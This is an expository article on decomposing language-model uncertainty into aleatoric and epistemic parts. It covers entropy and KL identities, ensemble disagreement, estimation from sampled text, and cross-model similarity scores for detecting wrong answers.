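# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in language models through ensemble disagreement

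## What are the two kinds of uncertainty, and why tell them apart?

A large language model generates text, including answers to questions, by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It usually picks each token at random according to probabilities it computes, so the same question can get different answers. Researchers in uncertainty quantification, which studies how far a user can rely on such answers, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or in the world, and would remain even for a perfectly informed model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and more data or a better model could remove it. One common way to separate the two is to compare the answers that an ensemble, or set of predictors, gives to the same question.

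Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with the question "Who is the president of this country?". The question doesn't specify the country or the date, so even a model that knew every president would be no better able to answer it. Such a question is underspecified, meaning that it has several readings, and a short clarification such as "this country is France" can pick out one of them. Randomness in the world also causes aleatoric uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, where no further context or training data can raise a prediction of heads above 50%.

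Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a good example of epistemic uncertainty in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. The question is clear and has exactly one right answer, which the model had evidently not learned and could not work out, because birthdays follow no pattern. They also show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, one should expect a model fresh from that training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

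### What each kind calls for

The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds have different remedies. For the president question, the model should ask the user to clarify. For the birthday question, it should search or admit that it has no answer; in the longer term, its developers could train it on more data. Hou and colleagues advise users to make the query more concrete in the first case and to supply the missing knowledge in the second, for instance by pasting it into the prompt. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, make a similar division and object that many existing methods return a single score that mixes the two sources. A system with only that score can detect uncertainty but has no basis for choosing a remedy. It might waste a turn of the conversation asking what the user means by "Adam Kalai's birthday", or run a search that can't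 establish which country "this country" is.

The distinction matters more when a model acts as well as answers. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) considers a shopping agent, a model that uses a web shop on a customer's behalf. The agent may report low confidence because the shop has many similar products, or because the customer asked for "a shirt" without giving a size or colour. It should go ahead carefully in the first case, but stop and ask the customer in the second.

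By default, current models do not handle this well. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its main referent removed. For example, a question about the tribe of which Geronimo was a chief became "Of which tribe was this chief?". The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 33.7% of the stripped questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% of their answers to the full questions. An answer to a stripped question counted as wrong if it missed the referent that the question's author had in mind. That is a harsh standard when the question no longer mentions the referent, but a real user who leaves something out also has a particular meaning in mind. Only 27 of the 471 answers to stripped questions stated an assumption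 or noted that context was missing, so a reader would rarely have noticed that the model had filled a gap.

The usual labels for the two kinds, "irreducible" and "reducible", need some care. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that the uncertainty in an underspecified question becomes fully reducible once the model can ask what the user meant. They also find that several published definitions of each kind contradict one another even in toy examples. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, likewise treat the split as a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on which models and inputs are allowed. It is therefore safest to keep the question's wording fixed, with no clarification allowed. Learning more can then resolve the birthday question but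 not the president question.

### From sampled answers to a distribution

Measuring either kind of uncertainty requires the model's probabilities over whole answers, but a model only computes probabilities for the next token. The simplest way to estimate the answer probabilities is to ask the model the same question many times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and count the answers in each group. Suppose we ask the president question eight times, and the model names the president of the United States four times, the president of France twice and the president of Brazil twice. The estimated probabilities are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

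The sorting step matters because the same answer can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris." Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in one group if each entails the other in the context of the question, as judged by a second language model. The second model can be too strict. In one of their examples, it separated answers with a full date from those with only the year, which made the first model appear uncertain even though it was consistent about the fact.

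A setting called temperature also affects the counts. Before drawing a token, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Near zero, the software picks the most likely token virtually every time, so repeated sampling returns the same answer. The measured spread therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model. Farquhar and colleagues drew their samples at temperature 1 and used one more answer, drawn at 0.1, as the model's best attempt.

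Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model. Further training to follow instructions and match people's preferences turns it into an instruct model, the kind used in chat products. Preference tuning is the part of this further training that uses judgements of which answer is better, through reinforcement learning or direct methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization). Preference tuning can also change how widely a model's answers spread.

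### Entropy, and how well it finds errors

Entropy turns a distribution into one number for how spread out it is. For a distribution p over answers y,

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y).

Entropy is the sum of each answer's probability times the negative logarithm of that probability. For the eight runs above, this gives 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.25 × 1.386 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 1.04 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, or 1.5 bits, the unit for base 2. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and for a given number of answers it is highest when all are equally likely. A model that gave every day of the year the same chance of being Kalai's birthday would have an entropy of ln 365, or 5.90 nats. Small samples can greatly underestimate entropy, since eight samples give an estimate of at most ln 8, or 2.08 nats, even when every answer is different.

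Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of answers that share a meaning. Farquhar and colleagues proposed using it to detect errors, because a model's final answer is probably unreliable if its sampled answers to the same question scatter over many meanings. They used ten samples per question. The main version weights each group by the probabilities the model assigned to the sampled texts. A discrete version, which performed about as well, only counts the answers in each group, as above, so it also works for models that return only text.

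They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. If two wrong answers have entropies of 1.0 and 0.3, and two right ones have 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Over 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings. The models were of the LLaMA 2 generation, so the exact figures are dated, but it is easy to see why grouping by meaning helps. The hedging words that models used unprompted in Sadi and colleagues' study predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56, though on different questions and models.

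### Both kinds, measured against the true answers

We can't tell from high entropy alone which kind of uncertainty caused it. We need something to compare the model with, and the natural choice is the true distribution of answers, written p*. For the birthday, p* puts all its weight on one date. For the president question, we can think of p* as the mix of answers that would be right across everyone who might ask. If half of them mean the United States and a quarter each mean France and Brazil, p* is 0.5 for the US president and 0.25 for each of the other two.

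The comparison uses the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p*‖p) = Σ p*(y) ln [p*(y) / p(y)].

The divergence is zero only when p and p* are equal, and it grows quickly when p is low for answers that are common under p*. If a model overweights the United States and answers the president question with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, its divergence from the p* above is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 2 × 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.1), or 0.22 nats.

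Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define both kinds of uncertainty with these two quantities. Aleatoric uncertainty is H(p*), the spread of the true answers. Epistemic uncertainty is KL(p*‖p), the distance of the model from them. The two add up to the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p(y) when the answers y come from p*:

−Σ p*(y) ln p(y) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p).

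This follows from writing ln p(y) as ln p*(y) − ln [p*(y)/p(y)] and multiplying out; the first term gives the entropy and the second gives the divergence. In the president example, the sum is 1.04 + 0.22 = 1.26 nats. The entropy doesn't depend on p, so improving the model can't change it. Tomov and colleagues call the sum total uncertainty. In work on ensemble methods, that name usually means the entropy of the members' averaged distribution, so "cross-entropy" is the safer term here.

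The table shows four invented cases, with values in nats. The last column is the entropy of the model's own distribution, the only one of these numbers we can estimate without knowing p*.

| Question and model | Aleatoric, H(p*) | Epistemic, KL(p*‖p) | Cross-entropy | Model's own entropy, H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President; the model gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which matches p* | 1.04 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
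| Birthday; the model gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to three dates, with 0.25 on the right one | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.04 |
| Birthday; 0.98 on the right date, 0.01 on each of two others | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Birthday; 0.98 on a wrong date, 0.01 on the right one, 0.01 on another | 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0.11 |

The model's answers have the same spread in the first two rows, but the model lacks information about the question in only one of them. Entropy is equally low in the last two rows, although one model is right and the other is consistently wrong. Semantic entropy cannot catch the consistent error, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Their method targets answers that vary arbitrarily, and they do not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

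### Why one model is not enough

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, make the same point with a coin. A predictor may give heads a probability of 50% because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it cannot tell whether the coin is biased towards heads or tails and has averaged over the two. Both predictors can be well calibrated, meaning that heads comes up half the time when they give it a probability of 50%, and their outputs are identical. Drawing more samples only measures the 50% more precisely. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of a single model's distribution can tell the two cases apart.

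An ensemble adds information by varying something and recording whether the answers change. Suppose that several models have learned about the coin separately. If they have all learned that it is fair, each gives heads a probability of 50%. If the evidence was thin, some may give 90% and others 10%. The average is 50% in both cases, but the models disagree only in the second, which is a sign of ignorance. The same should hold for the two running examples. Separately trained models are unlikely to invent the same wrong birthday, but on the president question they could all spread their answers over the same few countries. This relies on the models making different mistakes. If they all learned the same wrong date, they would agree on it, and the ensemble would look well informed.

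Hou and colleagues keep a single model and change the question instead. They attach different clarifications to the question and compare the answers. Adding "this country is France" or "this country is Brazil" should lead the model to name different presidents, while the birthday question has only one reading, so there is nothing to clarify. Disagreement between the clarified versions points to ambiguity in the question, rather than to missing knowledge as disagreement between models does.

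## How does disagreement between models split uncertainty in two?

An ensemble's total uncertainty is the entropy of its members' averaged distribution. If the members' predictions for a coin flip average 50% heads, the total is the same whether they agree that the coin is fair or disagree about its bias. We can distinguish these cases by splitting the total into two terms, one for how unsure the members are individually and one for how much they differ.

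### Deriving the split

Let the ensemble have M members, and let p_m(y) be the probability that member m gives to answer y. The averaged distribution is p̄(y) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(y), and the total uncertainty is H(p̄) = −Σ_y p̄(y) ln p̄(y). Writing out the average in front of the logarithm gives

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m [−Σ_y p_m(y) ln p̄(y)].

The bracket has the same form as the cross-entropy of p* and p in the previous section, with p_m in place of p* and p̄ in place of p. It therefore equals an entropy plus a KL divergence, H(p_m) + KL(p_m‖p̄), and so

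H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m‖p̄).

The first sum on the right is the average-entropy term, the mean entropy of the members' individual distributions. The second is the disagreement term, the mean KL divergence of those distributions from the average distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all members give the same distribution.

The disagreement term is also the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, which measures how much learning the member reduces uncertainty about the answer on average. Suppose we pick a member at random and draw an answer from its distribution. If we don't know which member was picked, the answer has distribution p̄, with entropy H(p̄). If we know it was member m, the answer has distribution p_m, and the entropy averaged over members is the average-entropy term. The mutual information is the difference between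 these two entropies, which by the equation above equals the mean KL divergence.

Mutual information is symmetric, so seeing the answer reduces uncertainty about which member produced it by as much as knowing the member reduces uncertainty about the answer. The disagreement term therefore can't exceed the entropy of a random choice among M members, which is ln M nats. That is 1 bit for two members and 2.32 bits for five.

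The table shows three pairs of members answering a question whose only possible answers are A and B, with values in bits.

| Member 1 (A, B) | Member 2 (A, B) | Total uncertainty | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The total is 1 bit in every row because the average is always 50% for each answer. Disagreement is zero when both members give 50%, and it accounts for the whole bit when they give 100% to opposite answers. In the last row, each member has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and its divergence from the average is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits.

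### Where the split came from

The split predates language models. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) used it for active learning, where a program chooses which example a person should label next. In the paper's Bayesian setting, training produces a posterior, a probability distribution over the model's possible parameter settings given the data, rather than a single model. The best example to label is the one whose label is expected to reduce the posterior's entropy most. That entropy is usually impossible to compute when there are many parameters.

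Houlsby and colleagues got around this by using the symmetry of mutual information. The expected drop in uncertainty about the parameters from seeing the label equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the label from knowing the parameters. The second quantity is total uncertainty minus average entropy, with parameter settings as the ensemble members. It requires only entropies over labels, of which there may be just two. The method picks examples where the averaged prediction is uncertain but each parameter setting gives a confident prediction. They called it Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, and the disagreement term is often called BALD too. They also pointed out that choosing by total uncertainty alone can fail badly, because the program keeps selecting examples whose labels are noisy.

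In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) measured aleatoric uncertainty by average entropy and epistemic uncertainty by disagreement. They tested this on three toy problems, using either disagreement or total uncertainty to choose new training data for small Bayesian neural networks over 150 rounds. Choosing by disagreement led to better predictions on two problems, with a test log-likelihood of 1.18 against 0.57 in the clearest case. On the third, the results were almost the same (−2.04 against −2.06) because total uncertainty and disagreement rose in the same places.

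Computing exact posteriors is infeasible for large networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed a non-Bayesian alternative, the deep ensemble, in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained several networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different random order of examples, and averaged the predicted probabilities. They recommended five networks by default. Training each network on its own random resample of the data made the results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

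### When disagreement means ignorance

The identity holds for any set of distributions, so calling one term aleatoric and the other epistemic requires assumptions about where the ensemble members came from.

These assumptions must make the two terms match the previous section's definitions, where aleatoric uncertainty was H(p*), the entropy of the true answers, and epistemic uncertainty was the divergence of the model from p*. Suppose that one of the members is exactly right and that, given the data, each is equally likely to be the right one. Then the average-entropy term equals the expected value of H(p*), and the disagreement term equals the expected value of KL(p*‖p̄). For example, if a coin lands on one side 90% of the time but we don't know which side, the true entropy is 0.47 bits and the averaged prediction diverges from the truth by 0.53 bits in either case, as in the last row of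 the table.

The reading therefore depends on the following conditions:

- The truth is among the models that the ensemble represents. Otherwise the members can share an error, which the average-entropy term then absorbs, as Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out.
- The members are a fair sample of the models that the data leave plausible. If they are too alike, disagreement is too low.
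- A model's weights contain everything that it takes from the training data. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, state this assumption explicitly in their derivation. An ordinary network meets it, because it computes its answer from the weights and the input alone.
- All members receive the same question. When an ensemble varies the question instead, as with Hou and colleagues' clarifications, the two terms exchange roles.

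Deep ensembles are an awkward fit for the requirement of a fair sample, since their members differ only in the randomness of training. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, examined how much this matters from a frequentist point of view, in which the parameters have fixed true values and uncertainty is about how much the fitted model would change with a new sample of data. They proved that when the model family contains the truth and the training set is large, the Bayesian disagreement term for a question with two possible answers is approximately

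v / [2p(1 − p)] nats,

where p is the true probability of one answer and v is the variance of the fitted probability across samples of data. The variance falls in proportion to the number of training examples, so doubling the data should halve disagreement. The denominator makes the same error count for more when the outcome is nearly certain. If the fitted probability has a standard deviation of 0.05, disagreement is 0.005 nats at p = 0.5 but 0.026 nats at p = 0.95.

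Jain and Bates then estimated the term with a bootstrap. They repeatedly gave the training examples random weights and retrained the model, then computed the disagreement between the resulting models. They proved that, under similar conditions, this estimate approaches the Bayesian value as the data grow. The estimate also splits into one part due to reweighting the data and another due to the randomness of training. A deep ensemble measures only the second part, but that part was larger in their classification experiments, which would explain why deep ensembles work as well as they do.

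It is less clear that this carries over to language models. The proofs assume that one setting of the parameters fits the data best, but in a neural network many settings compute the same function. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models that predict text one character at a time, and measured a quantity closely related to the disagreement term. After an early phase of training, it changed little with more data, whereas according to the theory it should keep falling.

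In practice, the most common case is a single model, or checkpoint. The disagreement term is then zero, because with M = 1 the average is the member itself, and its divergence from itself is zero. As Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, the split then counts all uncertainty as aleatoric, including what comes from missing knowledge. For instance, if a model guesses at Kalai's birthday, all its uncertainty would count as aleatoric. Researchers therefore use substitutes for a true posterior, such as the LoRA ensemble, in which they train several small sets of additional weights (low-rank adapters) on top of one shared model.

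### Estimating the terms for text

For a coin, each sum in the identity has two terms, but for text it runs over every possible answer. A vocabulary of K tokens gives K^L sequences of length L, so with 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible answers ten tokens long. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) applied the split to ensembles of translation and speech-recognition models, which, like language models, generate text one token at a time.

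We therefore have to estimate the terms from samples. Total uncertainty is the average of −ln p̄(y) over answers drawn from the ensemble, so one method is to draw some answers and average their negative log-probabilities. Another is to add up the entropies of the next-token distributions along each sampled answer. Malinin and Gales expect this to be more stable with few samples, because it uses the probabilities of every possible next token, not just the sampled ones. They also divide by the length of the answer, since a longer answer can have a higher entropy merely because it contains more tokens.

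The disagreement term is harder to estimate. The direct method averages ln [p_m(y)/p̄(y)] over answers drawn separately from each member, which requires extra sampling. A shortcut that needs less computation is to draw answers from the ensemble as a whole and compute the disagreement about each next token. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) lists scores of this type, which add up the token-level terms over the answer. But Malinin and Gales warn that the shortcut's estimate does not approach the disagreement over whole answers, however many samples we draw.

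Adding up disagreement token by token can overstate it. Suppose that one member always answers "3 July" and the other always answers "15 June", and that each date is two tokens long. They disagree by 1 bit over whole answers, and also by 1 bit about the first token. If that token is "3", the first member continues with "July". The second would never have written "3", but it still has to predict a next token, and if it predicts "June", they disagree by another bit. The sum is 2 bits, although two members can disagree by at most 1 bit.

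Malinin and Gales propose the reverse mutual information as an alternative. It averages KL(p̄‖p_m) instead of KL(p_m‖p̄), and we can estimate it accurately from answers the ensemble has already produced. However, subtracting it from total uncertainty doesn't give the average entropy, so it measures disagreement but doesn't split the total in two.

All of these methods compare wordings. If one member always writes "3 July" and the other "July 3", they disagree by 1 bit even though they mean the same date. Grouping the answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy, solves this and leaves far fewer possible answers. But if we then only count the answers in each group, small samples can make members appear to disagree when they don't.

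Estimating entropy from only a few answers can make identical members appear to disagree. Suppose two members both give A and B a probability of 0.5, and each is sampled twice. A member's two answers match half the time, so its estimated entropy averages 0.5 bits, while its true entropy is 1 bit. The estimate from all four answers pooled averages 0.78 bits. Subtracting the members' average from the pooled average gives 0.28 bits of apparent disagreement, although the true value is zero. Both estimates are too low, but the members' estimates are lower because each uses fewer answers.

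Having few members biases the disagreement term in the opposite direction, making it too low, because we compare the members with their own average, which lies closer to them than the average of all the models that training could have produced. The variance of a small sample is too low for the same reason, and is usually corrected by multiplying it by M/(M − 1), which is 2 for two members and 1.25 for five. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues apply this correction to the disagreement term. They justify it only for predictions that are close together, and they acknowledge that it assumes independent draws from one population, which their members are not. The correction fails for the members with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the table, where it would raise disagreement from 0.53 to 1.06 bits, more than the total uncertainty.

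### A substitute based on variance

The mutual information between answers and parameters can feasibly be estimated for language models when several separately trained models are available. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues computed this disagreement term for such ensembles at the level of single tokens. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in calling the estimate infeasible for language models. But Grünefeld and colleagues worked with one model at a time, and they wanted an epistemic score for every token of its reasoning trace, the text it writes before its final answer.

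They replaced entropy with variance. If we record 1 when the answer is A and 0 otherwise, the result has variance p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is now the average probability of A. The law of total variance splits this in two:

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(1 − p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m (p_m − p̄)².

The first sum is the members' average variance and serves as the aleatoric part, while the second is the variance between members and serves as the epistemic part. For two members with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the total variance of 0.25 splits into 0.09 aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. Depeweg and colleagues had already described a similar split for numerical predictions.

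A single model has no other ensemble members to compare with, so Grünefeld and colleagues approximate the variance between members. They calculate how strongly a token's probability responds to a small change in each of the model's weights, square these responses and add them up. If the sum is large, models with slightly different weights would give quite different probabilities. The approximation treats all weights as equally and independently uncertain, and it leaves out how large that uncertainty is. It can therefore rank tokens by epistemic uncertainty, but it isn't on the same scale as the aleatoric part, so adding the two doesn't give a meaningful total.

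They tested the method on five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using school mathematics problems and small logic puzzles. A simple classifier used the level and slope of the uncertainty over each trace to predict whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81 on mathematics but ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 on the puzzles. When given only one kind of uncertainty, it reached 0.78 with the aleatoric measures and did slightly worse with the epistemic one. Predicting errors doesn't test whether the method separates the two kinds correctly, because both can lead to errors.

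### The case against simply adding the parts

Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg accept the identity but doubt that its terms measure what their names suggest. In practice, the members are few and come from an approximation to the posterior, so their average can differ from the prediction the full posterior would give. This error affects all three terms. The average may also resemble no member's prediction. If half the members are certain of A and half of B, the average gives each answer 50%.

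A further problem arises when each member spreads its probability across the answers but the members favor different ones. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute this criticism to work by Wimmer and others in 2023. If one member gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the disagreement term is only 0.03 bits out of a total of 1 bit, so almost all the uncertainty appears to come from the question. The low value is defensible, because if either member were right, the averaged prediction of 50% would be nearly right too. It is reasonable for someone who wants accurate probabilities, but it could mislead someone who has to choose an answer and sees little sign that the models would choose differently.

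An alternative measure, the expected pairwise KL divergence, compares the members with one another instead of with their average. It is the mean of KL(p_i‖p_j) over all ordered pairs of different members. For the members with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 2.54 bits, against 0.53 for the disagreement term. For the 0.6 and 0.4 pair, it is 0.12 bits, about four times the disagreement term. The ratio is similar for any two predictions that are close together, so switching to this measure would do little to make such a pair stand out. It also becomes infinite when one member gives zero probability to an answer to which another gives a nonzero probability, and it needs 20 comparisons for five members instead of five.

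Gillis and colleagues propose a cheaper correction, which they call a variance gate. For each answer, they take the average probability p̄ and the standard deviation s across members, and compute

gate = 1 − exp[−p̄/(k·s)],

where k is an adjustable constant. The gate is close to 1 when the members agree, and close to 0 when they vary widely compared with the average. They multiply each member's probabilities by the gates, rescale them to sum to one, and then apply the entropy split to the result. The parts still add up, but to the entropy of the adjusted predictions, not to the original total.

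With the same k for both answers, the gate changes nothing in the three pairs in the table. In each pair, A and B have the same average and standard deviation, so they get equal gates, which the rescaling cancels out. The method only has an effect when the members agree more about some answers than others. Gillis and colleagues report that it performs competitively with the information-theoretic measures, but Gillis and Trappenberg, who both worked on the method, acknowledge in their survey that nobody has yet compared it with those measures on the standard tests with unfamiliar data. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so applying it to free text would first require grouping the answers by meaning.

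## How is disagreement measured between models that return only text?

The methods in the previous section need either the members' probabilities or several models trained for the purpose. Users of many commercial models have neither, since the developers return only text and keep the weights private. They can still ask one model the same question repeatedly and check whether its answers agree, but a model can repeat the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers by GPT-4.1 models to hard science and mathematics questions. The level of agreement among a model's answers was only a loose predictor of whether the majority answer was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

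*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers with each other and with answers from other developers' models. The method measures how similar the answers are in meaning instead of using probabilities, so it needs only text.

### The three scores

Hamidieh and colleagues call the model under test the reference model. They give the same prompt to it and to the other models, and sample several answers from each. A model called a sentence encoder turns each answer into a vector. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

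Averaging over pairs of answers from the reference model gives its self-similarity. Averaging over pairs with one answer from the reference model and one from another model gives the cross-similarity. The scores are then

aleatoric = 1 − self-similarity,

total = 1 − cross-similarity,

epistemic = total − aleatoric = self-similarity − cross-similarity.

Suppose the reference model gives the same wrong birthday every time, with small changes of wording, while the other models give different dates. If self-similarity is 0.95 and cross-similarity is 0.40, the aleatoric score is 0.05, the total is 0.60, and the epistemic score is the difference, 0.55. Someone who sampled only the reference model would see its consistent answers and could mistake the wrong date for a reliable one.

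Hamidieh and colleagues describe the total as the sum of the other two scores, but self-similarity cancels out, so the total measures only how much the reference model's answers differ from the other models' answers.

The printed formula for self-similarity also compares each answer with itself, which always gives a similarity of 1. With n answers, this makes the aleatoric score (n − 1)/n of its true value on average, so it is 10% too low with ten answers and 50% too low with two. The shortfall is added to the epistemic score. For example, if two identical models each answer A or B with equal probability, and two answers count as similar only if they match, the epistemic score should be zero, but it averages 0.25 with two answers from each model.

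### Choosing the other models

Ideally, we would compare the reference model with one whose answers follow the true distribution, p*. No such model is available, so Hamidieh and colleagues assume that the other models' answers follow p* when averaged together. They derive three criteria for choosing the models:

- They should cover the range of plausible answers.
- They should differ by more than noise, because near-copies of the reference model would agree with it even where it is wrong.
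- Each should count in proportion to its credibility, so equal weights are appropriate only if the models are about equally good.

Hamidieh and colleagues tried to meet these criteria by taking models of similar size and architecture from different developers and weighting them equally. Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that they tried many approaches that were more complex, but this one worked best. When they used copies of the reference model with noise added to the weights, the gains were smaller overall, as expected from the second criterion.

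The third criterion held less well. On a summarization task, the models' accuracy ranged from 12% to 48%, yet they all had the same weight. The assumption about the average is also strong. If none of the models has learned Kalai's birthday, averaging their guesses won't put all the probability on the right date.

### How the scores differ from the entropy split

The scores follow the pattern of a cross-entropy in which the model and the truth have exchanged the places they had in the first section:

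−Σ p(y) ln p*(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖p*).

The left side corresponds to the total, the model's own entropy to the aleatoric score, and the KL divergence to the epistemic score. Hamidieh and colleagues replace the logarithm with a similarity between answers. Suppose this similarity is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise, and the question has one right answer. If the other models' answers follow p*, the total is the probability that the reference model answers wrongly. The total is therefore closer to the cross-entropy than to the entropy of an ensemble's averaged distribution, and it is a natural score for finding errors.

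However, replacing the logarithm allows the epistemic score to be negative, unlike a KL divergence. Suppose the reference model answers A 30% of the time and B 70%, while another model always answers B. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. An answer from the reference model matches one from the other model with probability 0.70. The epistemic score is therefore 0.58 − 0.70 = −0.12. For the same two models, the entropy split gives 0.44 bits of average entropy and 0.17 bits of disagreement, for a total of 0.61 bits.

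The score also depends on which model is the reference, whereas the entropy split treats all members alike. If the reference is the model that always answers B, its self-similarity is 1 and the epistemic score is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. The average of the scores for the two choices of reference is 0.09, which is half the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard nonnegative measure of the distance between two distributions. Hamidieh and colleagues show in an appendix that their score is one of the two terms that add up to this squared discrepancy.

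A score of zero can occur even when the models disagree. A model that answers A and B equally often has a self-similarity of 0.5. Its cross-similarity with any model that uses only those two answers is also 0.5, even if the other model always answers A. Hamidieh and colleagues prove that a zero implies agreement only when the two distributions have equal self-similarity.

The aleatoric score differs from aleatoric uncertainty as defined earlier, because it measures the spread of the reference model's answers whatever the cause. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday would raise it, though the question is clear. If the other models' answers were spread just as widely over the same dates, cross-similarity would be as low as self-similarity, and the epistemic score would be near zero even though no model could reliably give the correct date. The entropy split would also put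 epistemic uncertainty near zero in this case.

### How well the scores find errors

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five instruct models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each model served in turn as the reference model. The ten tasks were seven question-answering sets, school mathematics (GSM8K), translation from German to English (WMT16) and summarization (XSum). To compare the scores using the same number of sampled answers, they computed the total uncertainty score from two answers by each of the five models and the aleatoric score from ten answers by the reference model. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, judged whether the reference model's first answer was right.

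The table shows each score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the five reference models, and the range of their accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 42–62% | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| CoQA | 93–97% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | 35–69% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| HotpotQA | 58–71% | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| NQ-open | 37–60% | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
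| QASPER | 30–45% | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| TriviaQA | 50–65% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 65–80% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| WMT16 | 91–97% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| XSum | 12–48% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The total uncertainty score beats the aleatoric score on every task. The gains are largest on HotpotQA (0.15), whose questions require facts from several documents; CoQA (0.14), whose questions are part of a conversation; and translation (0.13).

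The HotpotQA result is the most reliable of these. Hamidieh and colleagues used only 100 prompts per task, and on CoQA each model made between three and seven errors. Half of the average gain on CoQA comes from Mistral, whose AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.82 on about five errors. A person who checked 100 of the judge's decisions on other tasks disagreed with just under 6% of them, and a similar error rate could change the CoQA and translation figures considerably. For translation, another table in the paper gives averages of 0.32 and 0.38, which are inconsistent with the paper's scores for the individual models.

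The total did worse than the aleatoric score in eight of the 50 combinations of model and task, five of them with Llama as the reference. The largest drop, from 0.73 to 0.63, was on GSM8K. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on that task, so the others' mistakes probably made its right answers look uncertain.

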